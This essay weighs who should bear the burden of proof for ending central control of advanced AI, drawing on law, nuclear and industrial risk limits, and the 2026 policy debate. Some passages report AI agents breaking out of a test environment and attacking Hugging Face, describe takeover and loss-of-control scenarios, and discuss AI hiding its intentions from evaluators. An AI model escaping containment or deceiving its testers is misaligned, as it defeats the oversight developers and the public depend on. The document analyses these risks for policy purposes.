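# The burden of proof for declaring advanced AI risk resolved

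## Why AI might be put under central control, and what declaring the danger over means

Several proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would put the most advanced AI under central control, with a single project, government or treaty body deciding who may develop it. Their proponents mostly intend this control to be temporary. Ending or loosening it would take a declaration, meaning a formal finding that the risk from AI is low enough to allow this. One side would have to produce evidence for or against that finding and persuade whoever decides. Lawyers call this duty the burden of proof, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

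### Why anyone would want central control

The proposals respond mainly to two kinds of catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. The other is misuse that kills very many people, for instance with a biological weapon that an AI helped to design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, treat loss of control as the graver danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that humanity could probably survive misuse, but that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, might disempower humanity for good. The AIs could then cause human extinction, either by acting to prevent people from building competitors or as a side effect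 of pursuing goals that leave out human survival.

Warnings of this kind also come from inside the industry. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group with the same disregard for its developers' intentions could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

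Nobody has measured how likely any of this is, so the available figures are opinions. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. There is no record of past cases to check these estimates against, and anyone who tried to show that the risk had become small would face the same problem.

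The usual argument for central control of AI depends on competition, since a serious danger alone is not a reason for such control. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese halt, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. On this view, restraint works only if it binds everyone who could build the dangerous systems, so some authority has to enforce it. Scher and colleagues would also start early, because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

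Estimates of how much time is needed differ widely. Amodei believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects it will take many years to make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough, and would prepare for the work to take decades. Central control intended to be temporary could therefore last longer than the careers of the people who set it up.

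### A single project or a treaty

Central control could take the form of a single supervised project. One organisation, answering to one or more governments, would train the most capable systems, and the law would bar everyone else from training anything comparable. The project would still advance capabilities, but with no rivals, it could pause between steps for as long as its supervisors wished.

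A treaty could instead limit AI capabilities worldwide, and Scher and colleagues have drafted one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the upper limit. To enforce the limits, inspectors would locate the specialised chips that training requires. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

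A fixed cap on computation would weaken over time as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 3^5 = 243 times as much, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, and uses interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering to check compliance.

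The form of central control affects what evidence could support a later declaration that the danger is over. A single project would have advanced systems to test, but outsiders could examine them only with the project's cooperation. Under a treaty cap, nobody would have built systems above the cap, so a declaration would have to rest on predictions of how they would behave.

### How temporary control could become permanent

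Entrenchment means that nobody can remove central control that was meant to be temporary. This can happen even if those in charge start out in good faith. The body in charge would employ the inspectors, keep the register of chips and, if it were a single project, own the models. It would know more than anyone else about whether the danger had passed, but it would lose its powers if the danger had. Each year, its officials might sincerely judge that it was prudent to keep control for another year. If the AI under their control also gave them a large economic or military advantage, opponents might have no way to force them to give up control.

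Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their treaty are open to authoritarian abuse, such as central AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also suggest control by several states, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison with an unregulated race is a reason to begin central control, but it does not settle whether a council that had run the treaty for twenty years would give up that control.

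### Burden, standard, default and the two errors

A criminal trial shows how the parts of a proof rule fit together. The prosecution bears the burden of proof. The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden, is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The default, which is the outcome if nobody proves anything, is acquittal. Jurors who think the defendant probably did it, but who have a reasonable doubt, must acquit. Courts accept that some guilty people go free under this rule because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake.

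Drug approval protects a different party. A company that wants to sell a new drug must show the regulator, usually with controlled trials in patients, that the drug works and is acceptably safe. The regulator does not have to show that the drug is harmful. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, even if it would have helped some patients. A stricter standard lets through fewer bad drugs but holds back more good ones, and reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

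Central control can also end too early or too late. A premature end, while the danger remains, could allow the catastrophe that the control was meant to prevent. A late end keeps control in place after the danger has passed, and the harm this does is easy to underrate. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and if that is even partly right, each needless year of control means deaths that AI could have prevented. A long delay also gives entrenchment more time to set in.

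Central control of AI can either continue or lapse by default, and the people who draft its founding document may decide which without much argument. A treaty with a fixed expiry date lapses unless its members renew it, while a statute with no end date stays in force until it is repealed.

The burden of proof matters little in many disputes because the evidence clearly favors one side, but here it could matter more than anything the parties say. Suppose, for illustration, that an inquiry has a 10% chance of proving AI safe enough, a 10% chance of proving it still too dangerous, and an 80% chance of proving neither. Control then has a 10% chance of ending if the burden lies on those who want to end it, and a 90% chance if the burden lies on those who want to keep it. The facts about AI are the same in both cases, and the two rules would give the same result if the inquiry were certain to settle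 the question.

The inconclusive share will probably be large. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a current model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Lifland considers disputed judgement calls about blocking models practically unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment science. More research may narrow the uncertainty, but researchers can't repeat a civilization-wide risk to gather more data, the way a drug company can enrol more patients after an unclear result.

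### The debate in December 2026

No regime of central control exists, and the nearest thing to one in the United States is a voluntary pact. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. The government's security review of advanced models before release, which began in August, is also voluntary, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

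Leaders of the largest AI companies now argue in public for slowing down. When Amodei called for this in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, and according to AFP, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, backed a petition for government help in pacing development. Pacing here means much less than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that safe development is possible. He also proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies and a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

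Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for that wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, the 14-day wait by about two weeks, and the training delay by two or three days. These medians come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they are far shorter than the years that advocates of central control have in mind.

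Others want a pause or a ban. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February 2026, the British Labour peer Lord Hunt urged the United Kingdom to lead an international moratorium. He noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported that by September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both countries. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a separate objection to Amodei's plan, asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all when Anthropic was winning the commercial race.

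The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Democrats take over both houses in January 2027. However, Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto the bill.

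These proposals place the burden of proof differently. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, would let the government block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Companies would have to assess their own models, but under that wording development goes ahead unless someone establishes the risk. Lifland would hold back existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, so uncertainty counts against development. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarize a ban on superintelligence, with no stated condition for lifting it, and a pause on other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models, even if no one had found that the risk had fallen.

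## What exactly has to be shown

The claim that AI risk is resolved can be modest or very strong. The most modest version is that developers have examined one particular model and it will not cause a catastrophe in the uses they allow. A stronger version is that a known method makes any model safe up to a stated level of capability, including models not yet built. The strongest is that the world can withstand AI from unsupervised developers, whatever their methods or intentions.

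Some decisions need only the modest claim. If the project running central control wanted to release one model to the public, evidence about that model might be enough. Ending central control needs the strongest claim, because central control makes developers use the safe method. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulation, mentions algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Companies would have a reason to agree to use them under a strict limit on risk, but if the limit were removed, any company that dropped them could get far more out of the same chips.

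Even if every developer used the safe method, some danger would remain, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants a biological weapon. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that people focus too much on whether a "rogue" superintelligence could escape control. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. If he is right, even a complete solution to alignment would not show that control could end.

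Governments would have set up central control because they doubted that the world could withstand unsupervised AI, so to end it they would need some reason to think that this had changed. They would need one even though nobody had to show that the world could withstand cars or the internet before people were free to build them. Better defences, such as faster vaccines and more secure software, would count, and so would any ordinary laws that stayed in force.

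### Many small risks

The total risk depends on how many developers there are as well as how careful each one is. Suppose that 20 developers work independently and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% each year and about 18% over ten years. A regulator who assessed only one of these developers would find a risk of 0.1% a year, about a twentieth of the total.

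This result assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If all 20 used the same method, and it would fail either for everyone or for no one, their joint risk would be 0.1% a year. If the risks were independent but uneven, with 19 developers at 0.01% and one reckless developer at 2%, the total would be about 2.2%. Nearly all of that would come from the reckless developer, so evidence about typical developers would miss most of the danger.

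The number of developers would probably grow after control ended. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after ten years a system that had required a huge project would take about 1/59,000 as much computation to train. Many more people could then afford to build it.

### What a testable claim must fix

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether AI is "safe enough". A testable claim has to specify the harm, the period, the range of AI capabilities, the actors it covers and what the risk is compared with.

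The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a risk threshold as a limit that usually combines the likelihood of a harm with its size, such as the number of deaths. Loss of control is harder to define than deaths because an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. The AI Futures Project considers several possible thresholds. "More than a billion people are dead" is clear, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before that point. "The US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies" would be crossed earlier, but it is vaguer and may be harder to agree on.

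The period matters because small risks add up. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1% over a decade and nearly 10% over a century. The capabilities and actors covered also matter, because a finding about today's systems, or about licensed companies, may leave out whatever is most dangerous. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own plan for American companies would leave developers elsewhere uncontrolled, and that it is therefore unclear what level of risk regulators could realistically aim for.

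The risk if control ended could be compared with zero, with a fixed ceiling, or with the risk if control continued. No evidence could establish zero risk. A ceiling is simpler to state than a comparison with continued control, but the two can give opposite answers. Suppose the risk over ten years were 2% if control ended and 3% if it continued. Ending control would then be safer than continuing it, but would still fail a ceiling of 0.1%. Continued control carries risk because the project's own systems might escape, or someone might train a system in secret. Similarly, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that standing still is not perfectly safe once a risky technology exists. Further development can lower the risk by producing protective technology sooner, and by making society richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

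Someone with no stake in the outcome must also be able to check the claim. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that AI companies may underestimate their risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. A project that held central control would be tempted to overestimate the risks.

### State hazard and step hazard

A finding that AI is safe at one level of capability might not hold at the next, because moving to a higher level carries its own risk. This step hazard arises when developers train a system whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard instead grows with time spent at a given level, because a dangerous system that runs longer has more chances to do harm. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely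 by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time for it.

The economist Li Gan (2026) models this distinction mathematically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). State hazard adds to H with every month spent at a capability level, while step hazard adds to H with every unit of capability gained, regardless of how fast developers gain it. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to make AI safer.

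Suppose a system has a state hazard of 0.001 a month, and moving to the next level adds a step hazard of 0.05. If developers wait a year before taking the step, H is 0.012 + 0.05 = 0.062, which gives a 6% chance of catastrophe. If they wait three years, H is 0.036 + 0.05 = 0.086, or about 8%. If safety research during the two extra years halved the step hazard, H would be 0.061, almost the same as for the one-year wait.

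Years of safe operation under central control are evidence about state hazard at the levels the project has reached, but ending control would allow steps the project never took. In Gan's scenario, development runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without protection, the hazard at the end of that range would be about 57 times the monthly ceiling he uses, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. Gan assumes that safety findings keep protecting later, stronger models, and he notes that his results depend on this. The assumption is close to the claim that a known method works at every level, which is one of the things people seeking to end control would have to show.

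Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that researchers could show this before the strongest system exists. Until then, they can study only its precursors, and they don't know what algorithms it will use, which limits what they can test. He expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study the system itself, so some of the best evidence would arrive only after developers had built it.

### Tolerable levels in other industries

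Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set numerical limits on risk. In nuclear power, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the regulator usually sets the acceptable level and operators have to prove that their plants meet it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals by comparing the risks from nuclear plants with ordinary dangers. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death from all other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The policy statement containing these goals was not a regulation, but it influenced later regulatory decisions. According to Behrens and Özcan, operators must also show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive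 release below 1 in a million. Because these limits apply to each reactor, a country with 100 reactors at the core damage limit should expect core damage about once a century.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. An individual's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also regards the risk of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

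HSE based its limit for large accidents on the risk from industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, rather than on a theory of how much a life is worth. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE describes its numbers as guidelines and warns that this limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports ground.

Nuclear engineers can estimate very small probabilities because they can divide an accident into separate failures and study how often each one happens. British guidance on nuclear power stations, available from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives a simplified example. If the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown fails once in 100,000 attempts, both should fail together about once in 10 million years, provided that nothing disables both at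 once. The guidance warns against taking a result like 1 in a million literally, even after thousands of such calculations, since the engineers may have overlooked something. It is even more cautious about software, accepting no claim better than about one failure in 10,000 demands, because nobody can test a program on every combination of inputs. Advanced AI is also software, and there is no table of failure rates for the ways it might cause a catastrophe.

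### Numerical limits for AI

Proposed limits for AI risk differ widely. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to show that each kind of risk is below a level chosen by a regulator. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and for biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper doesn't specify the period these limits cover. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would allow ten times as much risk over a decade as the same limit applied to the whole decade.

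The AI Futures Project gives a much looser example, in which no company may incur more than a 1% existential risk per month. Gan calculates that a company at this cap would incur a risk of about 11% a year. Three companies at the cap would together incur about 30% a year. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

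It reached the 1% cap by asking what the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. It estimates, for illustration, that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to around 40%. Spread over three companies, that 40% is roughly 1% a month each. A body that controlled AI development worldwide would not have to worry about losing such a race, so the cap is a poor guide to when that body should give up control.

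AI companies' own safety frameworks rarely state a numerical tolerance for catastrophe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks, and every company got less than 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry.

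Most frameworks instead describe what a dangerous model could do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. The companies xAI and Magic relied more on benchmark scores, which do not measure the probability of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice, as METR quotes it, also requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities but leaves estimates of risk optional. By July 2026, several companies had published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and it urged Anthropic to adopt some tied to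 risk.

There is a reasonable excuse for this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability, but harder to evaluate reliably. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to show that the remaining danger is below 1 in 1,000, because the threshold includes no estimate of that danger. Outside assessors have not supplied an estimate either. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's report on frontier AI risk makes no quantitative estimates.

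### An example application

Suppose a single supervised project has controlled the most advanced AI for five years. Applicants now ask to end that control, claiming that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the following ten years is below 1 in 1,000. By catastrophe they mean that AI kills more than a billion people, or that governments permanently lose the ability to shut down advanced AI systems. The claim covers every developer in the world and every level of capability that anyone reaches in those ten years. The 1 in 1,000 limit stays the same however dangerous continued control would be.

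The table below converts some of the limits used or proposed elsewhere to the same ten-year period.

| Event | Limit | Chance over ten years at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual, at the level HSE finds broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, at HSE's upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Core damage at one US reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
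| Industrial accident killing 50 or more people, at HSE's limit | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 500 |
| Existential catastrophe from one AI company, at the AI Futures Project's example cap | 1% a month | about 70% |
| AI catastrophe from any developer, in the example application | 1 in 1,000 over ten years | 1 in 1,000 |

The applicants' ceiling is far stricter than the AI Futures Project's cap, though nobody proposed keeping that cap in place for ten years. But it is lax by the standards of industrial safety. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a person's risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, the most that HSE would normally let an industry impose on the public. HSE stops tolerating an accident that kills 50 people at only twice that frequency.

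Even this ceiling would be very hard to meet. If 20 independent developers shared the risk equally, each would have to keep its chance of causing a catastrophe below about 1 in 200,000 a year. The applicants would have to show this even for developers nobody could inspect.

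## Who has to prove the case

The applicants in the example would be arguing about systems that most of them had never seen. The project they wanted to end would own the models, the test results and the records of anything that had gone wrong. If the rule were simply that the applicants must prove their case, they would need evidence held by their opponent.

### Producing evidence and persuading

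Lawyers split the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence before the decision-maker, and a party that fails to do so can lose the point without a full hearing. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker once all the evidence is in, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different parties. In American employment law, a worker who alleges discrimination must first show some basic facts, such as that they were qualified for a job and the employer rejected them. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the decision, because only the employer knows the reason. The worker wins if the employer gives none, but otherwise still has to persuade the court that discrimination was the real cause. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1981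 that the burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout.

A similar split would work for central control. The project could have a duty to hand over its models, logs and failed tests, whichever side had to persuade the council judging the application. If the applicants had to persuade it, and the council was still unsure after the project had disclosed everything, control would continue. If the project hid its test results, it would have broken its duty, whatever the results showed.

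Discussions of AI testing often treat the burden of production and the burden of persuasion as one. Some evaluators assume that they must find danger in a model, and that the developer may release it if they find none. They then carry both burdens, although the developer has more staff, better access and more time with the model. Shifting only the burden of production would make the developer run the tests and publish the results, but it could still release the model after an ambiguous result unless the burden of persuasion shifted too.

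### The case for burdening those who would end control

In high-risk industries, the burden of persuasion usually lies on whoever wants to run the risk, such as a drug maker or reactor operator. Developers would bear the same burden under the affirmative safety standard that Wasil and colleagues propose for AI, and showing that they had dealt with some of the risks would not be enough. Regulators often ask for positive evidence of safety even for ordinary products such as infant cribs. By this reasoning, people who want to open advanced AI to everyone should have to make the same sort of case as a company that wants to start up a reactor.

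The comparison is imperfect because a company that applies to run a reactor controls the reactor, while the applicants here would have to vouch for developers they did not control, including some that did not exist yet. The project also develops dangerous AI, so by the logic of affirmative safety it should have to keep proving that its systems will not escape and that its power is not a danger. Wasil and colleagues list an unprecedented concentration of power among the harms, and a project that never gave up control would be a clear case of it. Affirmative safety puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to run a serious risk, which here includes both sides.

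The harm done by too much caution also differs between high-risk industries. Overcautious rules for aircraft mostly make flying more expensive. An overcautious drug regulator keeps good medicines from patients who then die, and it may escape blame because nobody can identify those patients. If AI could speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, central control of AI would be closer to the drug case.

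The size of the harm is a better reason to put the burden of proof on the applicants. Nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed everyone, but a council that kept control a year longer than necessary could then give it up. When the evidence is inconclusive, it seems sensible to risk the mistake that people can still correct. Precautionary principles are more formal versions of this idea.

This only works if people could correct a late end. Katja Grace, who is known for surveying AI researchers about the future of AI, thinks they could (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She considers the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. She also thinks that if AI development stopped, it would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put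 it out, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She finds the opposing view so odd that she admits she may be missing something.

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) takes the opposing view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. On this account, AI progress comes from the long-run fall in the cost of computing (Moore's law) and a huge rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", after which restarting would be difficult. However, this is mostly a reason to expect a slow restart. Computing would keep getting cheaper, as wolajacy accepts, and a single project that kept building more capable systems might not lose momentum at all.

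Entrenchment is a more serious problem for Grace's argument. She is writing about a halt, but the body running central control might be impossible to remove, even if the public remembered well what AI could do for them. If the chance of entrenchment were 2% a year, the cumulative chance would reach about 33% after 20 years, and people could no longer count on being able to correct the mistake of keeping control too long.

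### The case for burdening those who would continue it

Free societies generally expect anyone who holds an unusual power over others to keep justifying it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a state may not keep confining a psychiatric patient once the grounds for doing so have gone. In 1979 it ruled that the state needs clear and convincing evidence to commit someone. Ordinary patients do not have to prove that they are well. Central control of AI would restrict what companies may build and perhaps what researchers may study, and enforcing it could affect many other people. When Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for a pause, the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

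But a premature end to central control could endanger everyone, while a patient released by mistake endangers a few people. The project must still justify its power, but this difference affects how much justification is enough. Suppose the council must end control unless the project shows that the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the council thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, five times the threshold. If the council may act on its average estimate, the project keeps control even though nobody knows which figure is right. With a threshold this low, the project could probably meet its burden every year for as long as the experts disagreed.

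The project would also hold most of the evidence and might gain by withholding it. That is a good reason to give it the burden of production, but a weaker one for the burden of persuasion. Once outside examiners had the models and the records, the project would lose much of its advantage. The biggest remaining uncertainty would be how unsupervised developers would behave, and no one would be hiding the answer to that. The project's managers might also hide bad news as well as good news, such as the escape of one of its models.

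### Whether control could ever end

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that governments would probably keep extending a temporary halt to AI. He saw no way to strictly prove that a new AI system is safe. One of the main fears about AI is that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so passing a test would be weak evidence of safety. If companies had to prove safety before release, Barnett did not think they could do it in six months, and he doubted they could in decades.

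Barnett thought that waiting could make restarting harder. Computing power would accumulate during a halt, and developers could use all of it at once when the halt ended. Capabilities might then jump almost overnight. Governments that foresaw this might prefer to wait longer, which would make the eventual jump bigger. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. This was a personal judgement, made before the debate over pausing reached legislatures.

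Barnett's historical examples are mixed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, and its last reactors closed in 2023. But they closed because parliament voted in the summer of 2011 to return to an earlier government's policy of abandoning nuclear power, not because reactor operators had failed to prove something. Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that later became law. But it collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the lasting ban on tests in the atmosphere came from a treaty two years later. By contrast, in 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then lifted the halt in 2017 after adopting a procedure for reviewing them, without anyone having proved that they were safe.

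One answer to Barnett is that nobody needs strict proof. Regulators license reactors based on estimated probabilities, and they could do the same for AI. But nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. If applicants bear the burden of proof and nobody can meet the standard, the rule amounts to a ban with no end date. Some supporters of strict rules accept such a ban for the most dangerous systems, but would allow particular kinds of AI as developers learned to show that those kinds were safe. Regulators could then relax controls gradually without proof that all AI was safe.

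Others would accept a very long halt. Someone who thinks AI will otherwise probably kill everyone might gladly accept decades of delay for a one-in-five chance of learning how to build it safely. Barnett considers catastrophe much less likely, so he thinks the same delay would do more harm than good. They disagree mainly about how large the danger is, and no rule about the burden of proof would settle that.

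Barnett's argument also applies in reverse. Nobody can strictly prove that the danger remains, so if the project bore the burden, the same uncertainty would end control by default. Danger is somewhat easier to demonstrate than safety, since a single system that tried to seize power in a realistic test would be strong evidence, while no number of well-behaved systems could rule the danger out. But the project wouldn't get that evidence from an AI that hid its intentions. Barnett gives a good reason to think who bears the burden will decide the outcome, but that alone is not a reason to put it on the project.

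### If nobody established the emergency

Some critics reject the question because they think nobody ever made the case for emergency measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people could keep control of it by fairly ordinary means such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They preferred to make society more resilient, and warned that restricting AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure. If they are right, it would be unfair to make the applicants disprove a danger that nobody has established.

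In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) takes a milder position. He accepts that AI carries a real risk but sees "no realistic path" to its killing everyone for at least three years. The AI company Mechanize, which Barnett co-founded after writing his essay, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. Even if he is right, three years of safety would not be enough for applicants who have to make a claim about ten years.

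The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against the idea that ordinary precautions are enough, because a leading company's safeguards failed to contain its own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's view needs more defence now than when they published it, but the attack does not refute it, since the damage was small and much of their argument is about how slowly businesses and institutions adopt new technology.

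In cases about confinement, American courts have had to consider how much the starting point should matter. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a man acquitted by reason of insanity after trying to steal a jacket could be required to prove that he was no longer ill or dangerous before he was released. The verdict had already established that he committed the act and that mental illness was the cause. No such finding exists for an ordinary patient, so the state bears the burden of proof.

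Central control could follow the same principle. If a full inquiry found a grave danger before control began, it could be fair to make the applicants show what has changed. If legislators acted in a hurry because the danger might be grave, they had good reason to act but did not establish that the danger was real. The project should then have to establish that at the first review, with whatever evidence it has gathered since.

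### What happened to America's national emergencies

American emergency law offers evidence on how temporary powers end, because Congress has tried several defaults for when they expire. Before 1976, a national emergency continued until someone ended it, so nobody had to argue for keeping it. Becky Little reports in History.com that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over a banking crisis in 1933.

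The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and reversed the default. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, an emergency now lapses after a year unless the president renews it. At first, Congress could also end one sooner by a simple majority in each house, which the president could not block. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not use such "legislative vetoes". To end an emergency early, Congress must now pass a resolution that the president may veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

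In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Under the original National Emergencies Act, those votes would have ended it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell well short of the required two-thirds.

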